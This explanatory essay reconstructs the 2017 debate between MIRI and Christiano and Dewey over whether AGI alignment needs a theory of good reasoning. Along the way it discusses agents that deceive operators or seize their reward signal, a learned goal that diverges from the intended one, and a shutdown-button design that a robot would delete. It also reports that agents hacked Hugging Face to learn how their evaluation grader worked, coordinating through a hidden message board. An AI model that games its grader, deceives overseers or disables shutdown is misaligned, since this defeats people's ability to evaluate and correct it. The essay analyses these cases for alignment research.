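# Do AGI builders need a theory of good reasoning to judge their designs?

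## The 2017 dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could reason and plan across most subjects at least as well as people do. Alignment is research on making such systems pursue what their builders intend. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much theory this takes. One camp holds that developers first need a theory of good reasoning, a general account of what makes inferences and decisions sound for a reasoner that has limited computing power and is part of the world it reasons about. Without one, they argue, developers cannot tell whether to trust a machine's reasoning. The other camp expects to align trained systems directly, with methods developed from ordinary machine learning.

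### The parties and the dates

The first camp was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares was its executive director and Eliezer Yudkowsky its co-founder. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, wrote the clearest account of what motivated the theoretical work, and Rob Bensinger often answered the public's questions on MIRI's behalf. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, was on the other side. Daniel Dewey had to assess both positions because he led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI in 2016 while stating strong reservations about its research.

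MIRI's programme dates from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which named one branch of the work "highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) counted HRAD among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

The disagreement with Christiano was already public in October 2016, when MIRI took questions online (MIRI, 2016). A participant asked where MIRI and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers disagreed. Soares replied that the two sides did not even agree on what their main disagreements were, and he blamed mathematical intuitions that nobody had yet managed to spell out. But he did name one disagreement with Christiano, over how hard alignment would be if people lacked a correct, principled understanding of how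 a system does its abstract reasoning.

Taylor then wrote two posts, which MIRI had announced by mid-February 2017. The first compared Christiano's outlook with MIRI's in a list of eighteen intuitions. Christiano and MIRI shared four of these, including that a mind picked more or less at random would have goals far from human ones, and that a very capable agent would by default gather resources and deceive its operators. So both agreed that the danger was real. The second post set out the main reasons for HRAD.

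Taylor put "MIRI" in quotation marks because the organisation's staff did not all think alike. By "the MIRI view" she meant some combination of what Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein believed, and she checked several of the intuitions with Soares. She herself was leading a second MIRI research programme, on machine learning, and found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling.

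Dewey's assessment followed in July. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, reported that he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down a detailed case for HRAD. He fell back on a short one, and put the chance that mature HRAD work would be very helpful at about one in ten. Soares answered in the comments. He called the short case a decent summary of MIRI's reasons, reworded one of its premises, and disputed some of the rest. (Taylor had left MIRI by then or was about to, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017); MIRI's *August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to the exchange between Dewey and Soares.)

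The comments under Dewey's assessment also show how closely the parties were connected. Christiano, a critic who knew MIRI's work well, had been one of the four technical advisers Open Philanthropy consulted on the MIRI grant. One commenter recalled that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before shifting towards machine learning.

MIRI's claim was about what developers have to understand, and one can hold it without expecting anyone to write philosophical and logical precepts into the code. Outsiders tended to hear the dispute as a choice between two ways of building a machine, which is a fair first approximation but misses MIRI's point about understanding. Clark (2017), for example, asked in a newsletter on AI research whether safety should come from encoding such precepts into a system or from training it on what humans do and approve of.

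### Highly reliable agent design

Soares and Fallenstein divided alignment into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying goals that are good for people, and getting the agent to accept correction when its programmers have made mistakes. HRAD addresses the first. Even if it succeeded completely, researchers would still need to work out which goals to give the agent.

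The work relies on idealisation. Taylor explained in the 2016 question session that MIRI researchers typically ask how to achieve a result in principle, for example with unlimited computing power, and worry less about whether the method could run in practice. The work starts from two older ideals of this kind.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an ideal method of prediction. The reasoner receives a stream of bits and must predict the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate such a stream. A program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses start with more. The reasoner discards any program whose output conflicts with the stream, and its forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced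 in 2000, extends this method to choosing actions. On every turn, it uses the same kind of weighted mixture to estimate how much reward each course of action would bring, then takes the first step of the one with the highest estimate.

Neither could run on a real computer. An exact calculation would need unlimited computing power, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a given one will ever produce its next bit. Dewey nonetheless described the finished product of HRAD as something like a modified or expanded AIXI, a full and principled description of a system that reasons and acts to achieve a goal, ignoring efficiency. The four HRAD topics are largely areas where the existing ideals fail.

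**Induction from inside the world.** Solomonoff's reasoner and AIXI both sit outside the environment they study and interact with it only through inputs and outputs, whereas a real machine is part of its environment. For example, a computer might have to forecast the temperature of the sealed room in which it runs. Its computation warms the room, and a longer calculation warms it more, so the forecast is partly about the computation that produces it. Solomonoff's reasoner has no exact hypothesis for a world that contains the reasoner itself, because all its hypotheses are programs that an ordinary computer could run, and the reasoner is not such a program. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know which possible worlds contain a given algorithm, how to rank those worlds by simplicity, and how to score the algorithm's performance in them.

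They also objected that AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes. An agent that does very well by this standard would therefore probably seize control of the reward signal and neglect the state of the world that the signal was supposed to measure.

In **decision theory**, the standard method for making a good decision is to work out what would happen after each available action and choose the best. This method is hard to apply to a deterministic program, which will take exactly one action, because it requires a definite answer about what would follow from the actions the program will never take.

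The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A causal reasoner treats the opponent's move as fixed and defects, because defecting earns one point more whatever that move is. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so the players can only get 2 points each or 1 point each, and the causal reasoner gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein thought a satisfactory theory must respect this logical link between the players, but they conceded that nobody knew how to define it in general, for example when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or matches one's choice only 98 per cent of the time. They pointed to one partial success, in which programs that read each other's source code and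 act on what they can prove about it cooperate without leaving themselves open to exploitation.

**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, imagine a box with one chute at the top, two at the bottom, and a complicated set of ramps and levers between them. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners see every logical consequence of what they believe, so a reasoner with the complete blueprint would know at once which chute a ball will come out of. A real reasoner may study the blueprint for an hour and still be unsure. Nearly all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty, including any attempt to predict what a plan or a piece of software will do.

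MIRI had also made the most progress on this topic by 2017. Soares had earlier named five big open problems (the four topics here, plus what a goal refers to inside a realistic model of the world). In the 2016 session, he credited his colleague Scott Garrabrant's method, "logical induction", with serious progress on two or perhaps three of them.

**Reasoning about smarter successors.** Suppose a chess program has to approve a replacement that is meant to be a stronger player. It can't compute every move the replacement would make, since a program able to do that would already play as well. It has to judge the replacement on more general grounds. Soares and Fallenstein called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

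An agent's natural general reason to trust a successor is that the successor reasons much as the agent does, and the agent's own reasoning is sound. Formal logic makes the second claim hard to establish. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and such a system becomes inconsistent if it adopts the general principle that whatever it proves is true. An agent that relies on proof for its most critical choices therefore has difficulty justifying trust even in a successor no more powerful than itself. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that this might look like a quirk of formal logic, since practical systems would reason with probabilities, but they reported that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic versions of the problem.

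### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

None of these topics mentions neural networks, which by 2017 were the source of most progress in AI. In her second post, Taylor supplied terms that connect the topics to neural networks. She uses "top-level reasoning" to mean reasoning that a system does in a way its designers understand, for instance by running a well-understood algorithm. "Subsystem reasoning" is reasoning that the top level produces and that the designers, by default, do not understand as an algorithm.

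Her first example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go. Its designers chose a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position, concentrating on the promising ones. They had the program generate experience by playing against itself, and trained it with gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. All of this is top-level reasoning. The search also uses a policy network, which suggests moves for a given position. The network's way of choosing these moves is subsystem reasoning. Its rules came from training rather than from a programmer, and Taylor could say only that they might involve some sort of prediction of a move's consequences.

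AlphaGo is a mild case, because Taylor thought the search and the self-play training explained most of its strength. It also handles part of one HRAD topic, logical uncertainty, without any general theory. A comment under Dewey's assessment pointed out that AlphaGo deals with this uncertainty throughout, because the rules of Go determine who wins from any position under best play, but the tree of continuations is far too large to search in full.

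At the other end, Taylor imagined a program that learns video games by keeping the strategies that score well and combining them into new ones. The top level only selects strategies, and anything clever happens inside them. She expected that with enough computing power, the strategies' reasoning would overwhelm the part the designers understood. She expected the same even of Solomonoff induction, where some of the competing programs would contain reasoners that came to dominate the predictions.

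Whether reasoning counts as subsystem reasoning depends on what the designers understand, not on where the component sits in the code. If researchers worked out the algorithm inside AlphaGo's policy network, the network's reasoning would no longer count, even though its weights were the same.

### Prosaic alignment

Christiano started from what he called "prosaic" AGI, which he described in November 2016 as a system that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He gave prosaic AGI a better than one-in-ten chance and thought it would most likely come from reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward shapes a system's behaviour through trial and error. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning such systems directly, on the assumption that advanced AI will arrive by methods like today's machine learning.

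Christiano believed that people would not know how to align a prosaic AGI if they had one, and that building it would not necessarily teach them how. He wanted to start working on the problem at once because its general shape was already clear. In Taylor's terms, much of what such a machine did would probably be subsystem reasoning, because its designers would understand the training procedure well but would barely understand the algorithm it produced.

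## The argument, premise by premise

MIRI's staff made their argument across blog posts, a talk and forum comments in 2017, and none of them wrote it out as a numbered argument about what developers can judge. Taylor came closest to stating it directly in her first post, where she wrote that people who have not resolved their confusions about intelligence have no story for why an AI does what it does, and that it would be "pretty weird" for them to think the AI is aligned.

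Soares made related points in a talk at Google that April, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He said the most important part of alignment was being able to open up a system and confirm which targets it was really optimising for. He and Bensinger added to the argument in July, in the comments under Dewey's assessment. In December, a MIRI fundraising post (2017) described what the developers of a safe AGI would need to know about their system. The abstract of a 2015 talk, *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, had already argued that confidence in an agent requires a solid theoretical understanding of why it behaves as intended, as well as a practical version that seems to do so.

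Put together, these passages support the following argument. The numbering and the wording are a reconstruction.

1. AI systems powerful enough to matter will reason well about the consequences of actions.
2. By default, this reasoning will happen in learned parts of the system that the designers do not understand.
3. Good behaviour in tests does not show that such reasoning is sound or aimed at the right goal.
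4. To judge the reasoning from inside, people have to know what sound reasoning consists of.
5. Apart from research on a theory of good reasoning, no source of that knowledge is in sight.

The argument's two conclusions are that developers without a theory of good reasoning cannot tell whether to trust a learned system's thinking, and that they cannot tell which alignment proposals to believe.

### Taylor's five steps and four responses

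Taylor's second post gives a numbered argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it says little about what developers could judge beforehand. Her first premise is that the first AI systems capable of "pivotal acts", MIRI's term for actions consequential enough to end the period in which AGI threatens disaster, will use good consequentialist reasoning. That means they will be good at working out what actions lead to and choosing accordingly. Second, AI development will not, by default, produce such reasoning at the top level, where designers understand it. Third, it follows that the reasoning will be in subsystems. Fourth, reasoning that arises there will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests. She concludes that the first systems capable of pivotal acts will have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

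The reconstruction keeps the first three steps almost unchanged. It replaces the prediction that the goal will be wrong with the weaker claim that tests will not reveal whether the goal is right, which makes the argument easier to defend. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the post, suspected that selection during training would constrain a system's goal, in many cases to something reasonable. Taylor replied that very different final goals give a system the same intermediate ones, so it could do well in training whatever its final goal. If Cotton-Barratt was right, Taylor's catastrophe may never happen, but developers would still not know whether a particular system's goal was reasonable.

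Taylor thought people could respond to her concern in four ways:

- They could build only limited AI, use it as a tool, and do the reasoning about consequences themselves. She worried that this would take a lot of human labour and that people would reason less well than a superintelligent system. It might not matter if the important tasks turned out not to need general reasoning, or if global coordination made the loss of efficiency less important.
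- They could hope that algorithms the designers understand will go on doing most of the work, as in AlphaGo.
- They could look for a simple core of good reasoning and make sure that AI development builds on it. This is the main purpose of HRAD.
- They could try to align a "messy" AI whose good reasoning sits in a subsystem, which was the main part of Christiano's programme.

Limited AI avoids premise 1, and continued reliance on understood algorithms avoids premise 2. Christiano's programme accepts both, so it has to answer the argument at a later premise.

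### Reasoning about consequences, in parts nobody understands

Good consequentialist reasoning, as Taylor meant it, is the sort of thing people do when they predict how a group of people will behave over the next few months, carry out a plan that takes years, or work out how to write a program. People also learn to pursue useful stand-ins for long-term success, such as skills and money. She judged that the AI systems of 2017 could not reason like this. Later ones have come much closer. In July 2026, agents inside OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the grader in their evaluation worked. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher, described how a thousand of them used an improvised message board to coordinate a long sequence of exploits.

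Cotton-Barratt was more sceptical of this premise than of any other step. He expected the first systems capable of pivotal acts to reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves on a board but has no conception of the physical world. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with this view, since computer security is one such domain. It also fits his warning that some domains might be general enough for misbehaviour in them to cause large problems.

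Another commenter asked Taylor whether the argument needed the premise, because her later steps seemed to hold for a system that reasoned badly or only within one domain. The question is fair because a narrow system can be just as opaque as a general one. But the premise affects how far developers can rely on tests. They can test a Go program on positions much like those it will meet in use, whereas a system that plans about the whole world will eventually face situations nobody thought to test.

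Taylor's main evidence for premise 2 was that nobody had a theory of good reasoning to build on, and that theory usually lags behind practice. In her first post, she explains why MIRI did not expect ordinary AI research to produce one. Intuition 6 on her list is that people who study a confusing subject without breaking it down tend to move their confusion somewhere they no longer notice it. She thought most discussion of free will had this fault. Intuition 7 is that mainstream AI research does the same with the confusing aspects of intelligence. If researchers train a neural network to predict mathematical facts, the network has to handle logical uncertainty somehow, and may do it well. But the researchers learn little about logical uncertainty, because the way the network handles it is hidden in whatever the network learned.

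Taylor also saw how the premise might fail. AlphaGo lacked a general theory of logical uncertainty, and this had caused no trouble so far. AI researchers might develop enough tacit understanding to write algorithms that handle larger parts of the problem and are still about as well understood. She reported that MIRI had a strong intuition against this, and said she was somewhat confused about the details.

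One reader of her second post was quite confident that learned subsystems would become smarter than the algorithms around them, because systems would learn how to learn. The reader also expected the result to be a pile of hacks with no simple, complete description. This view supports premise 2 but counts against premise 4, since a theory of sound reasoning may be a poor guide to such a system.

### What good behaviour in tests shows

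The best support for premise 3 comes from Soares's Google talk. Natural selection, he pointed out, is the only engineering process known to have produced a general intelligence, and it optimised brains only for genetic fitness. People nevertheless ended up valuing love, beauty, good food and much else that had merely correlated with fitness on the ancestral savanna. An observer at the time might have had trouble telling whether people valued these things or fitness itself, because behaviour that served one usually served the other. The difference is clear now that people use birth control to get things they value without passing on their genes.

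Soares expected something similar from a black box trained by gradient descent. Its goal would correlate strongly with the intended goal during training, but diverge sharply in some new environments or when the system had many more options.

He also explained why the system would not correct such an error by itself. False beliefs about the world make it worse at whatever it is trying to do, so it has an incentive to improve them. It has no such incentive to correct a wrong goal, because pursuing that goal loses it nothing by its own standard and need not make it less effective. More testing of the same kind might not help either, because the two goals produce the same behaviour in all the situations the developers have tried.

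Dewey agreed with part of this. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he was fairly sure that some failures would not appear in early systems, because they require broad capabilities and very powerful reasoning. But he thought at least some informative failures would probably appear early enough to help. This makes premise 3 less alarming, since developers could learn of some problems early. The premise still holds, because they could not conclude from an absence of failures that everything is right.

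The evidence for the premise is also uneven. Soares's example, which concerns goals, shows how a system could behave well for the wrong reasons. The texts contain less evidence on whether tests can reveal unsound reasoning. The most relevant point is Taylor's passing remark that some judgements, such as those scientists make about distant galaxies, get no fast feedback.

### Judging the reasoning from inside

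If tests are not enough, developers have to look at the reasoning itself. Premise 4 concerns what they need to know to do that, and the argument depends on it more than on any other premise. Its support is mostly intuition. Taylor warned that she usually could not convey an intuition in text, and that a reader might follow the words without finding them compelling.

Intuition 5 is that people can often resolve a confusion by finding the algorithm that would have produced it. Taylor called this cognitive reduction and modelled it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of free will. Intuition 8 applies the method to intelligence. Her example is minimax, an idealised way of playing a two-player game. For each possible move, the player assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, then chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Taylor thought that someone could,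 in principle, have derived minimax by observing their own thinking during a game.

When a program approximates minimax, its designers can explain its moves, since it makes each one for the same reason an idealised person would. They also know what a fault would look like, such as a search that overlooks one of the opponent's replies. Taylor wanted the same sort of explanation for an AI that assists people, and suggested that designers imagine how they would think if they were assisting aliens. Intuition 9 is that designers who lack this explanation need a quite different account to conclude that their AI is aligned, and she found it hard to imagine one.

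Soares described a similar requirement in terms closer to engineering. He said that standard research on algorithmic transparency did not really address his problem, and he preferred the word "understanding". He wanted to know what kind of cognitive work a system does and how that work relates to its objectives, so that engineers would have concepts for making sense of what they found. Transparency and understanding do differ, because an engineer can read every number in a network and still not know whether a pattern among them amounts to planning, let alone good planning.

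None of this quite shows that developers need a general theory of good reasoning. Soares mainly wanted to find out what a given system was optimising for, and people might manage that for one system without being able to say what makes inference sound in general. Writing under Dewey's assessment, Soares gave a reason to think the general theory would help. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so developers who understand logical uncertainty broadly should know something about all such systems. That makes the theory useful for inspection, but it doesn't show that inspection requires it.

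In the Google talk, Soares proposed a test for whether the knowledge was missing. People understand a problem in principle if they could solve it with an arbitrarily large computer. They have understood chess in this sense since Claude Shannon's early paper on it, because a large enough computer could lay out every possible continuation and work backwards from the final positions. But even with an arbitrarily large computer, Soares could not have built a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

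By the same test, though, he could use something like AIXI to write a program that powerfully optimised the future in no particular direction. He concluded that people were less obviously confused about capabilities than about alignment. So the strawberry example shows that people did not know how to direct a powerful reasoner, but it is weaker evidence that they lacked an account of reasoning.

Premise 5 describes the state of the search. Dewey wrote in his assessment that MIRI, or at least Soares and Yudkowsky, assigned some probability to there being an approach that would make HRAD unnecessary, but did not know of one. He did not think they would rule out other kinds of basic science on AI. Taylor conceded more, writing that nobody had yet cleanly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to study good reasoning, and that one could imagine studying it by thinking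 about how to train systems that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Someone who accepts the first four premises therefore has a reason to want a theory of good reasoning, but does not yet have a reason to prefer MIRI's way of looking for one.

### From systems to proposals

The first conclusion follows if tests and inspection are the only ways to judge a system, because tests are not enough, inspection requires a theory, and the theory does not exist. But developers might instead trust a system because of how they trained it, for example if people had approved the steps in its reasoning. Dewey's favoured alternative, learning to reason from humans, depends on this possibility.

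The second conclusion needs a further step. An alignment proposal is in effect a prediction that a certain method will produce a certain kind of system, and people who cannot recognise that kind of system will struggle to assess the prediction. Soares wanted formal theory partly so that engineering decisions would not rest on "sophisticated and clever-sounding verbal arguments that turn out to be subtly mistaken".

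His talk contains a good example of such an argument. Suppose a robot is filling a cauldron, and its operators have a button that is meant to suspend it. If the robot scores points only for a full cauldron, it has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button. A natural proposal is to make the robot indifferent to the button. While the button is off, its score is N, the score for its normal task. When the button is on, its score is S + θ, where S rewards being suspended and θ is a correction:

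θ = (the highest expected N it can achieve) − (the highest expected S it can achieve)

If the robot can expect at most 0.9 from filling the cauldron and at most 1 from being suspended, θ is −0.1 and the robot expects 0.9 either way. It therefore has no reason to press the button or to guard it. But the formula is equivalent to telling the robot that nobody will ever press the button, so the robot will approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build a helper that ignores the button.

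The proposal sounds fine in words, and its flaw appears only when someone works through the mathematics. This is evidence for the second conclusion, but it is limited because ordinary calculations of expected score were enough to find the flaw, without a new theory of reasoning.

### Dewey's basic case and Soares's corrections

Dewey put MIRI's reasons in a different form. His "basic case", which he worded together with his colleague Holden Karnofsky, has four steps:

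1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in an advanced system's design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Without such a description, then, the designers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

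This argument is about making mistakes, whereas Taylor's ninth intuition is about being unable to tell whether one has made any. The two fit together because a mistake that designers notice in time need not do much harm. Dewey agreed with much of the basic case. He thought people should be very worried if they had no description of what an advanced AI was doing that made them confident it was aligned, but he mainly doubted whether HRAD would supply that description. He did mention that basic science can help engineers design better tests, a benefit that connects the basic case with premise 3.

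Soares reworded the step about minor mistakes to say that designers can make many intuitively small mistakes early on that leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. The choice must have looked like a detail, but a program that copies text without knowing its length can easily write past the space reserved for it, and Soares noted that the choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later. A mistake of this kind may not cause a disaster immediately, but it makes all later attempts at safety harder and is hard to undo.

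He also rejected the idea that MIRI was asking for perfection. He expected any large software system to have plenty of trivial flaws, and he did not think AGI code had to be bug-free or proven safe to be worth running. Outsiders had the opposite impression. Jeff Kaufman's *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), from the same month, described the view associated with MIRI as a search for the foundations of "provably aligned AGI" and listed the need for proof among the field's three main points of disagreement. Bensinger, too, denied in the comments that MIRI had chosen its research to bring the risk of catastrophe to zero or near zero.

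Soares then described how he expected an AGI project to fail if its team cared about safety. Most likely, the team either could not build AGI at all, or could easily tell that its system was misaligned but could not work out how to align it in any reasonable amount of time. The second case seems to conflict with the claim that developers cannot judge their systems, because the team judges its system correctly. The two are consistent if bad behaviour can show that a system is misaligned but good behaviour cannot show that it is aligned. The first conclusion would then apply only to confirming that a system is safe.

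Soares's last correction concerned the kind of failure MIRI had in mind. Dewey thought the basic case was about "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody can name in advance. Soares gave these less emphasis and said MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it considered easy to foresee. When someone asked for examples, a reply that Issa Rice attributes to Soares in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020) gave three: a system might be drawn to extreme solutions, optimise something that matches the intended goal only while the system is weak, or have an incentive to mislead its programmers.

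The reply added that open problems in HRAD do not usually correspond to particular failures. MIRI expected the work to help with many failures at once, because developers who understand, say, counterfactual reasoning will understand the first AGI systems better in general. This brings the corrected basic case quite close to premise 4, since in both the benefit of theory is that developers understand what their system is doing.

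### Whether judgement is impossible or only worse

On a strong reading of the argument, people without a theory of good reasoning cannot judge a learned system at all. On a weak reading, they can, but they will make more errors.

Most of what Soares wrote supports the weak reading. In a comment on Dewey's assessment, he wrote that designers with an incomplete understanding of what it means to optimise objectives in realistic environments would have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error. In a comment on Taylor's second post, he said he wanted the relevant reasoning to happen in "transparent boxes", but accepted that people could build highly capable systems without understanding good reasoning. He worried that such systems would be much harder to align. In autumn 2016 he had written that the first AGI designs were unlikely to be alignable unless researchers had a fairly principled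 understanding of how their systems reason. These are all claims about difficulty or probability. Taylor went a little further, since she could hardly imagine another story that would justify confidence, but she only called the lack of one suspicious.

MIRI's December fundraising post comes closest to the strong reading. MIRI wrote that developers "must be able to explicitly state and check all of the basic assumptions" behind their account of why the system is aligned and effective. They would need to explain how the system allocates all of its AGI-grade computation, and allow only modifications after which they could still explain this. MIRI modeled this standard on secure software, which builders design so that security professionals can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities.

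But the post requires developers to understand their own system, and it treats theory only as a means to that understanding. MIRI studied gaps in the field's understanding of reasoning, hoping to learn which approaches to AGI would be easy to understand and align. The post also describes only the most plausible route to a good outcome and grants that less likely routes deserve some resources. Some readers mistook its list of steps for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI.

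Later statements lean the same way, with one exception. Rice sorted the public arguments for HRAD into three possible cases and tentatively concluded that MIRI's staff often seemed to be making the least demanding one, which is that AGI builders who remain confused about reasoning will probably get alignment wrong and that even an imprecise theory would help them. The exception is a remark by Abram Demski, who joined MIRI after working on its problems from outside. Rice quotes him as finding AI safety work "fairly hopeless" while people are still so radically confused about rationality and agency.

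Even Demski's remark expresses despair about the work and doesn't prove that judgement is impossible. To establish the strong reading, MIRI would have had to show that no partial understanding of a learned system could justify trusting it, and none of these texts contains such an argument. The weak reading is much easier to believe, but it leaves open how much worse developers would judge without the theory, and whether better tests or training could make up the difference.

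## Understanding a theory and building a system that implements it

The claim that AGI builders need a theory of good reasoning can mean at least four things, and people on both sides of the 2017 dispute switched between these meanings. Spam filters are a simple example, because engineers have built many kinds and already have a good theory of how to weigh uncertain evidence, which is one part of the job.

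- Implementation: the system itself carries out the computations the theory prescribes, or a controlled approximation of them. The filter works out how likely each message is to be spam by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.
- Ground-up construction: people can build at least one capable system on principles they understand. They have one good filter and can explain why it sorts messages as it does.
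- Prediction: people can take any system, including one they did not design, and use the theory to forecast roughly how it will behave. Given any filter at all, they can foresee what kinds of message it will block.
- Judgement: people understand reasoning well enough to tell whether a particular design reasons soundly, or to notice that they cannot tell.

Premise 4 requires builders to judge their designs. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and the words "free" and "prize" are each four times as common in spam as in other mail. A filter that treats the words as independent evidence will put the odds that a message containing both is spam at 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if the words always appear together, the second adds nothing, and the right odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Someone who knows probability theory can recognise this fault in a design. Even if the filter is a neural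 network that never applies Bayes's rule, she knows to check whether it counts the same evidence twice.

A system can also implement a theory without anyone understanding how the system reasons, as Taylor expected of Solomonoff induction. Conversely, a theory can help people understand a system that doesn't implement it. Engineers use mechanics to understand bridges, for example, even though a bridge doesn't compute anything.

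### Some system or every system

Rice took the contrast between building and predicting from a comment by Demski, and Rice and Manheim expressed it in logical notation. In their notation, P(x) means that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the advanced AI system x will act. Building a system from the ground up requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one x (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires a theory that makes it true for every x (∀x P(x)).

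Rice and Manheim call a way of building a system "satisfying" if, roughly, the operators have a good idea of how the system reasons internally and someone in the habit of looking for security holes could be confident it is aligned. Builders who need only one such system can choose the method they understand best and avoid today's machine learning altogether. A theory for prediction, by contrast, has to apply to whatever systems other people build, including black boxes.

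One commenter on Rice's post found this too ambitious and cited Rice's theorem, a computer science result named after a different Rice. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide from a program's code, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a method that is right about every program, but people might still make rough predictions about the systems they encounter.

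Judgement concerns the particular x that developers are thinking of building or running, so it doesn't fit either formula exactly. If developers are free to reject every design they can't assess, they need to find only one that passes, which is close to ∃x P(x). If competition forces them to use whatever training produces, they have to assess systems they would not have chosen, which is closer to ∀x P(x). The amount of theory they need therefore depends partly on how free they are to reject designs.

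Rice called the three possible cases for HRAD "worlds". We are in a given world if that case is MIRI's real motive and the real subject of the disagreement.

In World 1, the aim is deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a muddled question clear enough to think about without contradiction. This may produce only an imprecise theory, or none at all. In World 2, people need a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up, and in World 3 they need one that predicts arbitrary agents. Rice and Manheim renamed these cases deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. They added a more modest case, incidental utility, in which HRAD has some value for safety but need not be a priority. Their example was Wei Dai's argument that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures.

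The 2017 argument belongs in World 1. It is an argument for having people who know what sound reasoning consists of, and they could know a good deal about that without a finished theory. Rice noticed that some of MIRI's own examples of deconfusion were not mathematical, such as clearing up the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AGI.

But the 2022 paper makes this case more strongly than Rice did in 2020. Rice wrote that people who stay confused are likely to get alignment wrong, while according to the 2022 paper there is no hope of aligning AI without deconfusion. Rice's wording better fits most of what MIRI's staff wrote in 2017.

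Rice and Manheim also looked for people who held the more demanding views. They cited Demski for precise specification. He expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, though he did not necessarily claim to be working towards it. They found nobody at MIRI arguing for prediction, but John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, said he was working on it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds no new laws to quantum mechanics but allows physicists to predict things they could never work out particle by particle.

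HRAD's defenders need only one of these cases to succeed, along with some reason to doubt that other safety research will be enough. Showing that no precise theory of rationality exists would defeat the precise specification and prediction cases. To defeat the deconfusion case as well, a critic must argue that an imprecise theory would not help.

### Dewey's axioms and Soares's reply

In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey called HRAD a "complete axiomatic approach", which is a more demanding goal than deconfusion. He expected it to produce a set of axioms that completely describe any one aspect of reasoning. Researchers would choose the axioms because they are desirable in themselves or imply desirable properties. The axioms of probability are a familiar model. One argument for them is that a bookmaker can sell a set of bets guaranteed to lose money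 to anyone whose betting odds violate them.

If HRAD produces axioms, engineers would need a way to make a real system obey them. Dewey wrote that they would have to apply the results through "theoretically satisfying approximation methods", and he doubted that this would work. His objection is close to the demand for implementation. Later in the comments, he said HRAD and his preferred approach differ mostly in which aspects of a system's behaviour people specify by hand and which they set it up to learn.

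His basic case for HRAD can also be read another way. It concerned "a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason". Even if nobody could build a system from such a description, people could still use it as a standard for judging systems built in other ways.

Christiano, who knew MIRI's programme well, also read it as a blueprint, so this reading was not just an outsider's mistake. In the same comments, he described MIRI's traditional goal as breaking thinking down into steps that people can describe explicitly and run on transistors, such as performing one step of logical deduction or adjusting the probability of a hypothesis.

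Soares replied that by useful foundational understanding he meant things like the role of Bayesian justifications in machine learning. He thought a good formal model of rationality under logical uncertainty would probably be useful in a similar way. A textbook case shows what a Bayesian justification does. Designers often fit a model by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ(prediction error)² + λ Σw²

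The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. This penalty can be derived from assumptions about the errors and the weights, though at first it looks like just a trick that improves predictions. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², and before seeing any data the designer expects each weight to follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ², then the most probable weights given the data are those that minimise the formula with λ = σ²/τ². If σ² is 4 and τ² is 2, λ should be 2. If noisier measurements double σ² to 8, λ should rise to 4.

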